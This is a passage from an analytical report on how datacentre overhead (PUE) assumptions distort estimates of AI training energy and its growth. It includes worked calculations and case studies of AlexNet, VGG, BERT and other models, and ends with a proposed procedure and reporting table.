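The equal shares are hard to defend as a description of the industry. In 2010, 79% of the world's compute instances were in traditional datacentres, according to the news report on the global model. The effect on the average can be roughly reconstructed. Suppose that hyperscale sites had a PUE of 1.25, as in the US model, and cloud sites 1.75. An equal-shares average of 1.75 then requires 2.25 for traditional sites. Giving traditional sites 79% of the weight and splitting the rest evenly produces:

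0.79 × 2.25 + 0.105 × 1.75 + 0.105 × 1.25 = 2.09

That is higher than the US model's 1.9 for 2010 and Uptime's 1.98 for 2011, but all three are well above 1.75, so 1.75 is probably too low an estimate of the industry average.

A mixture of equal thirds might still be a fair guess for AI if researchers had better access to efficient buildings than the average office did, and so used fewer traditional sites. But Morand and colleagues give no evidence for that mixture, and an even split between server rooms and hyperscale sites would be just as easy to argue for.

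The line also starts from an average of all three kinds of site in 2010 and ends at a value for hyperscale sites only in 2018. This is why it falls by 31%, while the average in the cited study fell by 25%. A 25% fall from 1.75 would give 1.31 in 2018. The steeper line is consistent only if all AI training had moved to hyperscale sites by 2018. Strubell's own language-model experiments from that year, which ran on desktop graphics cards, are a likely exception.

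The straight line is a simplification. Uptime's survey suggests that ordinary sites made most of their gains by 2013, which would put the true curve below the line in the early years. If overhead fell mainly because AI teams moved to the cloud, the drop may have come later, and the true curve would be above the line until then.

### How much a PUE of 1.1 leaves out

If the interpolated PUEs are right, an estimate that assumes a PUE of 1.1 understates the true energy by a fraction of 1 − 1.1/PUE. The shortfalls below use unrounded PUEs.

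| Year | Interpolated PUE | Shortfall from using 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.61 | 32% |
| 2014 | 1.48 | 25% |
| 2016 | 1.34 | 18% |
| 2018 | 1.20 | 8% |

For a 2012 model, a constant factor of 1.1 adds 0.10 kWh of overhead to each kWh of computing, while the line gives 0.61 kWh, so the constant leaves out five-sixths of the overhead. By 2018 it leaves out half. The line is flat from then on, so the estimate of total energy stays 8% too low and the error no longer affects the trend.

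### Why a changing error affects growth and a constant one does not

Call the IT energy for training a model C and the true PUE of its datacentre P. The true energy is C × P. An estimator who uses a constant K calculates C × K instead. For an early model (1) and a late one (2):

Estimated growth = (C₂ × K) / (C₁ × K) = C₂ / C₁

True growth = (C₂ × P₂) / (C₁ × P₁)

Estimated growth / true growth = P₁ / P₂

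The constant K cancels out when one model's estimate is divided by another's, so the estimated growth in energy use is the same whether K is 1.1 or 1.58. Leaving PUE out altogether, as Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia did, also gives the same growth. The error in the growth comes from the fall in the true PUE, while the error in each individual estimate also depends on K. Using a PUE that is 10% too low in every year would make every estimate 10% too low but give the correct growth.

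Based on the interpolated values, assuming any constant overhead overstates the growth in training energy from 2012 to 2018 by a factor of 1.61/1.20, or 1.34, which is about 5% a year. For example, if a 2012 model needed 1 MWh of IT energy and a 2018 model needed 100 MWh, their total energy including overhead would be 1.61 and 120 MWh. That is about 75-fold growth, but an estimate with constant overhead would show 100-fold.

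In the later study, Morand and colleagues make a version of the constant-error argument. They accept that PUE may understate overhead, but say that a different adjustment they had proposed in an earlier paper would not alter their findings because it amounts to "a higher multiplicative factor for all models". That is true only if the factor is the same for every model. Overhead shrank over time, so they were right to replace the constant 1.1.

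The factor of 1.34 depends on how steeply the true PUE fell at the sites where people trained models. The alternatives give a wide range:

| Assumed path of the true PUE | PUE in 2012 and 2018 | Growth overstated by | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line by Morand and colleagues | 1.61, 1.20 | 1.34 times | 5.0% |
| Global model, steady fall | 19% lower in 2018 | 1.24 times | 3.7% |
| Uptime's site average | 1.80 to 1.89, 1.58 | 1.14 to 1.20 times | 2.2% to 3.0% |
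| Epoch AI's curve for models | 1.20, 1.14 | 1.05 times | 0.8% |
| Google's own sites | 1.12, 1.11 | 1.01 times | under 0.2% |

The line by Morand and colleagues gives the largest distortion of the five because it includes a complete move of AI training to hyperscale sites. An individual team's overhead could have fallen further. For a team that moved from a server room with a PUE of 2.0 to a Google building at 1.11, assuming a constant PUE would overstate growth in energy use 1.8-fold.

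Epoch AI's guide to its model database gives a PUE curve based on Google's published figures. The curve stays at 1.23 up to 2008, then falls by about 0.8% a year to 1.08 in 2025. This in effect assumes that everyone trained models in datacentres about as efficient as Google's. For 2014 the curve gives about 1.18, while the separate method Epoch AI uses for GPU clusters gives 1.31.

The power draws that Epoch AI lists for individual models don't seem to follow this curve, because they include a nearly constant multiplier. This distorts any growth rate calculated from them, though only slightly if Epoch AI's curve is right.

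### The hidden gain in efficiency

Assuming a constant PUE also leaves out part of the improvement in how much computation a datacentre gets from its electricity. Computation per unit of facility energy is computation per unit of IT energy divided by the PUE, so an estimate with a constant PUE counts only the gains from chips and servers.

Patterson and colleagues treated the datacentre as a separate source of savings. They calculated a 1.4-fold gain by comparing the average PUE of 1.58 for 2018 with 1.11 at Google's Iowa site. They thought cloud datacentres were about twice as efficient as a typical company's once server utilisation and other factors were included, but they used only PUE because it is easy to measure. Their 1.4 compares one site with the average in a single year, and it is slightly larger than the 1.34-fold gain from the interpolated line over six years.

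How much of the efficiency gain a constant PUE hides depends on how fast the hardware was improving. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, as of 2025. If the same rate held from 2012 to 2018, hardware alone would have raised computation per kWh 7.5-fold. With PUE also falling along the line, the gain for the whole facility would have been 10.1-fold, or 47% a year. An estimate that assumed a constant PUE would show only the 7.5-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in PUE would account for about an eighth of the total improvement.

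Morand and colleagues' main finding is a rebound effect, in which people respond to more efficient technology by using more of it, so the expected savings don't appear. Correcting the PUE raises the estimated efficiency gain and lowers the estimated growth in energy use by the same factor, because the amount of computation stays the same. Efficiency improved more than the constant-overhead estimate implies and offset slightly more of the growth in computation, but energy use still rose.

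### Other errors in the same estimates

The PUE was one of several assumptions in these studies, and not the largest.

| Assumption | Likely effect on estimated energy | When it would distort growth |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.1 for every year (2024 study) | 32% too low in 2012, 8% too low in 2018 | Whenever the true PUE fell |
| Processors at full power (both studies) | Up to twice the true figure | If the real load changed over time |
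| No memory (2024 study) | Perhaps 10% too low | If memory's share of the power changed |
| Chips reach 27% of peak speed (both studies) | −17% to +10% on average with other ratios | If the ratio changed over time |
| No development runs (both studies) | Could miss half of the total or more | If teams did more or fewer test runs per model |

Morand and colleagues assumed that GPUs and main processors drew their full rated power (TDP) throughout training. In 2024 they said this should overstate energy by at most a factor of two. In the later study they kept the assumption and defended it, citing a comparison of measurement tools that found it accurate. Other measurements point to a moderate overestimate. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton describes tests in which training never reached the TDP, and suggests 75% of TDP as a rule of thumb, with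 a wide range around it. At 75%, assuming full power makes estimates a third too high.

Combining that with the PUE error shows how a level can look right when the trend is wrong. For a 2012 model, the two errors nearly cancel:

(1.1 / 1.61) / 0.75 = 0.91

The 2012 estimate is 9% too low. For a 2018 model, the same calculation gives an estimate 22% too high. Someone who checked the 2012 estimate against a meter reading would find it close and might conclude that the constant PUE did no harm. But the estimated growth between the two years would still be 1.34 times the true growth, because only the PUE error changed.

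The 27% figure is used to estimate training time. Where developers had published the training time and the number of chips, Morand and colleagues multiplied the two. Elsewhere they divided the number of arithmetic operations by the chip's peak speed and then by 0.27, since chips rarely reach their peak. They got the 27% by comparing the two methods on 100 models for which both were possible. The fit was very tight, and the ratio was the same for small and large training runs. They did not test whether it changed over time, but it probably didn't change much, because the largest runs are mostly recent and their ratio was the same.

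They also tested how sensitive the results were to this ratio by replacing 27% with 20% and 35%. The average carbon footprint came out 16.7% lower with 35% and 10.1% higher with 20%, but the sizes of these two changes may have been swapped. The ratio affects only the 44% of models whose training time they had to infer. Raising it to 35% cuts the time for those models by 23%, or about 10% averaged over all models. Lowering it to 20% lengthens their time by 35%, or about 15% over all models. The published figures would fit if the average fell by 10.1% with 35% and rose by 16.7% with 20%. Either way, the change in the average is smaller than the PUE error for 2012 and about the same size as the one for 2016.

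Development runs are the biggest omission from the estimates. Morand and colleagues counted only the final training run, but they cite work showing that the smaller models a team trains while settling on a design can account for at least half of the total footprint. Nobody has a record of how this share changed for the models in the database, so its effect on growth is unknown.

### Why the two studies do not isolate the effect of PUE

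Comparing the 2024 results with the later ones doesn't isolate the effect of PUE, because Morand and colleagues changed several things at once. The later study has 29 more models with an estimated training time, and it includes memory, which the 2024 study left out. They assumed 512 gigabytes of memory for a server with four workstation cards and 192 gigabytes for one with two ordinary cards.

These other changes mattered more, as shown by the share of the carbon footprint that comes from making the hardware. The median share was 15% in the 2024 study and 23% in the later one. Extra overhead alone would have lowered this share, because it increases the electricity used in training. The rise most likely came from including memory, whose absence Morand and colleagues had blamed for the low value in 2024.

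Isolating the PUE effect would require rerunning the later estimate with the same dataset and server assumptions, but with the earlier constant PUE of 1.1 instead of the line. This should be easy because Morand and colleagues have published their code.

### The effect on the fitted growth rate

In the later study, Morand and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training energy against release date for 223 models and found a slope of 0.000858 per day. The logarithm must be natural, since their regression for training time has an intercept of 1.3 and e^−1.3 is the 27% they quote. The slope is 0.313 per year, and e^0.313 is 1.37, so energy grew by about 37% a year. The 95% range, based on the standard error, is roughly 29% to 45%.

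This rate already includes the falling PUE. A constant PUE would have made it higher, but by less than 5 percentage points, because the PUE line is flat after 2018 and the data run to early 2025. If the models were spread evenly from 2012 to 2025, a constant PUE would have raised the fitted rate from 37% to about 40%. More of the models are recent, which shrinks the effect, but the regression gives recent models less weight, which enlarges it. Even adding the full 5% for every year would give 44%, which is within the margin of error.

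The conclusion that training energy rose exponentially therefore still holds. Training energy grew 37% a year, or 6.6-fold between 2012 and 2018, and IT energy alone grew 8.8-fold. Falling overhead could have cancelled that growth only if the average PUE in 2012 had been above 10. The worst case that Bashroush and Lawrence considered for an in-house site was 3.0.

Morand and colleagues' regressions also cover metal depletion, which PUE barely affects because almost all of it comes from making the hardware. Their estimates of it rose by about 34% a year. These estimates depend on the same training times as the energy estimates, so they aren't independent evidence, but they show that the growth doesn't come from how the study treated overhead.

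The spread between models is also far larger than any PUE correction. Release date explains only 32% of the variation in training energy. In Epoch AI's list of power draws, models published in early 2018 range from 450 watts, for a Salesforce language model, to 210 kilowatts, for a Google image-recognition model. A PUE correction of 1.34 is hard to see against this more than 400-fold range.

Assuming a constant overhead matters even less for the largest models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If hardware became 40% more efficient each year, the IT energy used to train them grew about 2.9-fold a year. Total energy, allowing for the falling PUE, grew 2.8-fold.

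The correction matters most where estimated energy use barely changed. In 2024 Morand and colleagues noticed that the energy use of the less demanding models in the database seemed to rise from 2012 to 2019 and then fall, returning to its 2012 level by 2023. They warned that there were too few such models to be sure. If a 2012 model and a 2023 model have the same estimated energy use under the constant PUE of 1.1, the interpolated PUEs make the 2023 model's estimate about a quarter lower than the 2012 model's.

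## Which overhead fits a particular early model

By using an interpolated PUE, Morand and colleagues assume that every early model ran at a site with average overhead for its year. AlexNet (2012), VGG (2014), Google's translation system (2016) and BERT (2018) provide a small test of that assumption. AlexNet's developer trained it in a bedroom. Google trained its translation system and BERT on its own computers, almost certainly in some of the industry's most efficient buildings. VGG's developers, at the University of Oxford, used a single machine and did not describe the room that housed it.

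For the three models with a known setting, the interpolated PUE is too high by 8% to 61%, while a constant 1.1 is within 10%. Four famous models can't show where people usually trained early models, and they probably over-represent research from large companies, but they do show that an individual model's overhead can be far from the average.

### Energy under three assumptions

The estimates start from the number of chips and the training time that the developers reported. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the average power of GPU servers during training at 75% of their rated power. GPUs account for about 70% of a server's power, so dividing by 0.70 allows for the other parts:

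IT power = number of GPUs × TDP × 0.75 / 0.70

BERT ran on Google's TPU chips, so its estimate uses the average power that Patterson and colleagues measured for the TPU v2, which was 221 watts per chip including the rest of the system. Energy figures in the table are in kWh.

| Model | IT energy | With PUE of 1.1 | With interpolated PUE | With best evidence for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 69 | 76 | 111 (PUE 1.61) | 69 (PUE 1.0) |
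| VGG, 2014 | 450 | 495 | 664 (PUE 1.48) | 450 to 1,125 (PUE 1.0 to 2.5) |
| Google's translation system, 2016 | 2,220 | 2,440 | 2,970 (PUE 1.34) | 2,490 (PUE 1.12) |
| BERT base, 2018 | 339 | 373 | 407 (PUE 1.20) | 377 (PUE 1.11) |

The IT energy estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter or more. Such an error would change every figure in a row by the same percentage, so it doesn't affect the comparison between PUEs.

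### AlexNet and the meaning of PUE in a bedroom

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto developed AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded most computer-vision researchers to adopt deep learning. Their paper reports five to six days of training on two GTX 580 graphics cards but does not give the location. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum, reports that the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. This is good evidence because Hinton reviewed the article and Krizhevsky answered questions for it.

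Each card has a TDP of 244 watts. Over five and a half days, or 132 hours, the computer would have used:

2 × 244 × 0.75 / 0.70 × 132 / 1,000 = 69 kWh

PUE doesn't have a natural meaning for a computer in a house, which has no UPS or chiller and no meter separating the computer from other appliances. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues recommend a PUE of 1 for a personal computer, and the only likely reason to use a higher value is air conditioning. If an air conditioner removes three units of heat for each unit of electricity, which is typical, the PUE would be 1.33 while it was running. In winter, the computer's heat would replace some of the house's heating, but PUE doesn't account for reused heat, so 1.0 is still the sensible value.

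AlexNet was trained in a bedroom, so using the interpolated PUE of 1.61 for 2012 overstates its energy use by 61%. The constant of 1.1 overstates it by only 10%, because a bedroom happens to have about as little overhead as a hyperscale site.

An estimator who knew only the developers' affiliation would probably have made a worse estimate than either. They would naturally have guessed that graduate students in 2012 used a university server room. The US model's PUE for server rooms that year, about 2.55, would have given an estimate of 176 kWh.

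Leaving out the development runs affects the estimate far more than any of these choices. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network for a year. If the computer ran continuously that year, it used about 4,600 kWh, or 66 times as much as the final run. The true figure is probably lower, since he is unlikely to have kept both cards busy all year.

### VGG and the unknown room

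VGG is a family of deep image-recognition networks from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) reported in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that each network took two to three weeks to train on a machine with four Nvidia Titan Black graphics cards. Four cards drawing 250 watts each for two and a half weeks use 420 kWh of IT energy.

The reported time is plausible. Training took 370,000 steps of 256 images, or about 95 million images. *MatConvNet* (2014), which describes image-recognition software from Oxford, gives a speed of 20 images a second for a 16-layer VGG network on one Titan Black. Simonyan and Zisserman's training ran 3.75 times faster on four cards than on one. At that speedup, four cards would process 75 images a second and take about 15 days to process 95 million.

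The location of Simonyan and Zisserman's machine is much less certain. The machine may have been the one used to test *MatConvNet*, or one like it. That was a Dell server with two eight-core processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and four Titan Blacks, and people usually keep servers in a server room because they are noisy. But Simonyan and Zisserman described theirs only as an "off-the-shelf" system, and a workstation with four cards can sit under a desk.

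That leaves a PUE between 1.0, for an office machine with no separate cooling, and 2.5, for a US server room in 2014, interpolated from the inputs of Shehabi and colleagues (2018). Oxford is cooler than most of the US, so a server room there may have needed less cooling. If the machine was in a room that matched the US average of 2.5, the interpolated PUE understates VGG's energy by 41% and the constant of 1.1 understates it by 56%.

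The average PUE of a server room may overstate the overhead of a single machine, because much of the cooling in a small room runs whether or not anyone adds another server. If the UPS is 85% efficient and the air conditioner removes three units of heat per unit of electricity, one extra kWh of computing draws 1.18 kWh through the UPS and needs 0.39 kWh of cooling, a total of 1.57 kWh. The extra energy that VGG caused might therefore correspond to a PUE of about 1.6, even in a room with an average of 2.5. Carbon accounts normally use the average because the fixed overhead has to be assigned to someone.

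The paper's entry for the 2014 ImageNet competition combined seven networks. If each took as long to train as the estimate assumes, training all seven used about 3,150 kWh of IT energy, and the total including overhead was between 3,150 and 7,900 kWh, depending on the room that housed the machines.

### Google's translation system and BERT

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the software that replaced Google Translate's phrase-based method. Training a basic English-to-French model took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. The researchers worked at Google but did not name the datacentre, so the company's 2016 fleet average of 1.12 is the best available estimate of its overhead. The interpolated value of 1.34 is 19% higher.

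The GPU count is a bigger source of uncertainty. A K80 is a card with two GPU chips and a TDP of 300 watts. The table assumes that the 96 GPUs were chips, on 48 cards, because four cards per machine is a common arrangement. If the researchers were counting cards, the IT energy would double to about 4,440 kWh. An optional refinement stage added about three days, which would raise the energy by half if it used the same GPUs.

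Google released the language model BERT in 2018. It trained the base version on 16 TPU chips and the large version on 64, for four days each, according to *BERT* (2018). The notes accompanying the code state that the models were trained "at Google". Google's *Environmental Report 2019* (2019) gives a fleet-wide PUE of 1.11 for 2018, so the interpolated value of 1.20 is 8% too high and 1.1 is 1% too low. With overhead, the large version used roughly 1,500 kWh, about four times as much as the base version.

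Strubell and colleagues published a higher estimate for the base version, 1,507 kWh. They had no public figures for the power of a TPU, so they used the time that Nvidia reported for training a BERT model on 64 of its V100 GPUs, which means their estimate describes Nvidia's run rather than Google's. The difference in hardware accounts for a factor of 2.8 in the fourfold gap between 1,507 and 377 kWh, and the PUE of 1.58 accounts for a factor of 1.4.

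The same kind of overstatement appears in an estimate for Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. *Green Algorithms* (2020), the paper behind the carbon calculator of that name, starts from 30 days on a group of TPUs drawing 288 kilowatts, which is 207,360 kWh. It arrives at 164,488,320 grams of carbon dioxide. That total is exactly what a PUE of 1.67 and a grid intensity of 475 grams per kWh would give:

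207,360 × 1.67 × 475 = 164,488,320

The estimate for Meena used the calculator's default overhead of 1.67. Patterson and colleagues give 1.09 for the Georgia datacentre where Google trained the model, so the overhead alone made the estimate 53% too high.

### BLOOM and the national supercomputing centres

Many researchers without a company's resources train their models at publicly funded supercomputing centres, which are neither server rooms nor hyperscale sites. The clearest case is BLOOM, a 2022 language model that an international group trained on France's national supercomputer, Jean Zay. The table that Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce lists a PUE of 1.2 for BLOOM.

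The interpolated PUE for 2022 matches BLOOM's 1.2, while a constant 1.1 understates BLOOM's energy by 8%. BLOOM is too recent to count as an early model, and a centre's PUE in 2022 is weak evidence for the PUE of similar centres in 2012. Estimating the energy of an early model trained at a similar centre would require that centre's own PUE for the year of training.

### Kind of site and date compared

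The table shows how much the kind of site mattered in 2014 by applying different PUEs to a job that uses 450 kWh of IT energy, such as training one VGG network. All the PUEs except Google's are interpolated between the 2010 and 2020 inputs from Shehabi and colleagues (2018).

| Kind of site in 2014 | PUE | Total energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own sites | 1.12 | 504 |
| Hyperscale, US average | 1.20 | 541 |
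| High-end | 1.70 | 766 |
| Mid-tier | 1.90 | 857 |
| Localized, or server closet | 2.00 | 900 |
| Server room | 2.50 | 1,125 |

The same job would have used 2.2 times as much energy in a server room as at Google. The date has much less effect within one kind of site. From 2012 to 2018, the PUE of a server room fell from about 2.55 to 2.40 in the US model, which cut total energy by 6%. At Google's sites the cut was 1%. Even the interpolated PUE, which also reflects a move to hyperscale sites, changes estimates by a factor of only 1.34 over those six years.

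The 2.50 could be far from the true PUE of any given room, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. With a PUE of 2.0, the average that Bashroush and Lawrence chose for in-house sites, the job would still have used 1.8 times as much energy as at Google.

The interpolated PUE therefore describes any one building poorly. It might still be about right for the average of many models, if the share that ran in server rooms fell steadily during the decade. Nobody has collected the locations of enough early models to check.

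### When the correction matters

Early models used too little energy for the choice of PUE to noticeably change an estimate of AI's total energy use. The three estimates for AlexNet differ by at most 42 kWh. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022) reports 13.8 MWh for eight days of training a language model with 6.1 billion parameters on 256 GPUs. That run stopped 13% of the way through, and a complete one would have used about 103.5 MWh. Uncertainty about the overhead of the room where VGG was trained amounts to 675 kWh for one network, less than 1% of that.

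A ratio depends as much on a small denominator as on a large numerator. The table compares AlexNet's final run with GPT-3's training, which used about 1,170 MWh of IT energy.

| PUE assumption | GPT-3's energy as a multiple of AlexNet's |
|---|---|
| Constant 1.1 for both | 17,000 |
| Interpolated PUE (1.61 and 1.20) | 12,600 |
| Best evidence for each site (1.0 and 1.10) | 18,600 |

Replacing the constant with the interpolated PUE makes the estimate of energy growth from AlexNet to GPT-3 worse, because the interpolated PUE is higher for AlexNet, which actually ran with less overhead than GPT-3.

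Another objection is that carbon emissions depend on the electricity grid as well as on PUE, and grids vary far more than datacentres do. Strubell and colleagues used the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kWh, or about 433 grams. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* gives 15 to 20 grams for the cleanest grids, so the same job could emit more than 20 times as much in one country as in another. Morand and colleagues used the recorded PUE for BLOOM but still put its footprint at 220 tonnes, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80 tonnes, because they had assumed the wrong location and electricity mix.

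This is a good reason to find out the location first, but PUE still matters. Errors in PUE and in the grid's carbon intensity multiply, so understating a server room's energy by half also halves its estimated emissions on any grid. Energy estimates depend on PUE but not on the grid. Someone who knows which datacentre a model ran in can often look up both its PUE and its grid.

Missing records are often a bigger obstacle than the choice of PUE. Of the 897 models in the copy of Epoch AI's database that Morand and colleagues used, 22% have a training time, 19% have a number of chips and 15% have both. Most of the others have no reliable estimate of IT energy to multiply by a PUE. Where an estimate exists, the developer's name helps in choosing a PUE for models from the largest companies, which usually train on their own or rented cloud servers. The name is less helpful for universities, as AlexNet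 shows.

Correcting the PUE therefore matters when someone quotes the energy of a single early model, compares a university's model with a large company's, or calculates growth from a handful of models, the earliest from before about 2018. It makes little difference to a model that Google trained in its own datacentres after 2012, or to a trend fitted through hundreds of models.

### A procedure for choosing a PUE

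Some researchers already choose a PUE by the kind of operator. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* uses 1.1 for datacentres that hyperscale companies own and 1.25 for all others, whatever the year. That is reasonable for recent large models, but for a model trained in a server room in 2014 it would give half the energy that a PUE of 2.5 does. A procedure that also works for early models could go like this:

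1. Look for the place where the developers trained the model. The paper may not give it, so check the notes published with the code, later interviews and histories, and ask the developers if possible. Don't infer the room from the affiliation alone.
2. If the operator published a PUE for that site in that year, use it. If there is only a company-wide average, use that, after checking that it covers the kind of building involved. Facebook's published figures, for example, almost certainly leave out the space it rented.
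3. If only the kind of site is known, use a value for that kind of site and year, such as those in the 2014 table. Add a range, because sites of the same kind differ. Bashroush and Lawrence's range for in-house sites is 1.5 to 3.0.
4. For a computer in a home or an ordinary office, use 1.0 and state that it leaves out any air conditioning.
5. If even the kind of site is unknown, give the energy as a range. For 2014, PUEs of 1.12 and 2.50 cover most possibilities. If a single number is necessary, use their geometric mean, 1.67, which is at most 1.5 times too high or too low for any PUE in the range.

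For a group of models whose sites are unknown, an average such as the interpolated PUE is a reasonable choice, as long as the result is not used to estimate the energy of any one model. The estimator should also check whether using a constant PUE changes the conclusion.

At every step, the estimator should check that the IT energy covers the whole server and excludes overhead.

### What developers could report

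Developers could prevent most of this guesswork. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand and colleagues propose a standard table for papers that present a new model. The last column below compares the items in their table with the original papers on AlexNet, VGG, Google's translation system and BERT.

| Information | Details to report | Original papers that give it |
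|---|---|---|
| Training duration | Time | All four |
| Card model | Name | All four |
| Number of cards | Number | All four |
| Server model and configuration | Name, number of processors, amount of memory | None in full |
| Type of datacentre | For example, laboratory facilities or hyperscale | None |
| Hardware usage during training | Ratio | None |
| Datacentre efficiency | Typically PUE | None |
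| Datacentre location | Country or state | None |

The developers of all four models reported enough to estimate the chips' energy to within a factor of about two, but nothing about the buildings that housed them. The omission is understandable because people read these papers to reproduce the results, which don't depend on the buildings.

The proposed table would be more useful if its PUE entry stated the period covered, whether the value was measured or a design value, and whether it applied to one site or a whole fleet. Developers who also report the energy used should state whether it includes overhead, to prevent the double counting that affected GPT-3's figure. Even without a PUE, stating the type of datacentre would help a great deal. For VGG, this would have shown whether 1.0 or 2.5 was more accurate.
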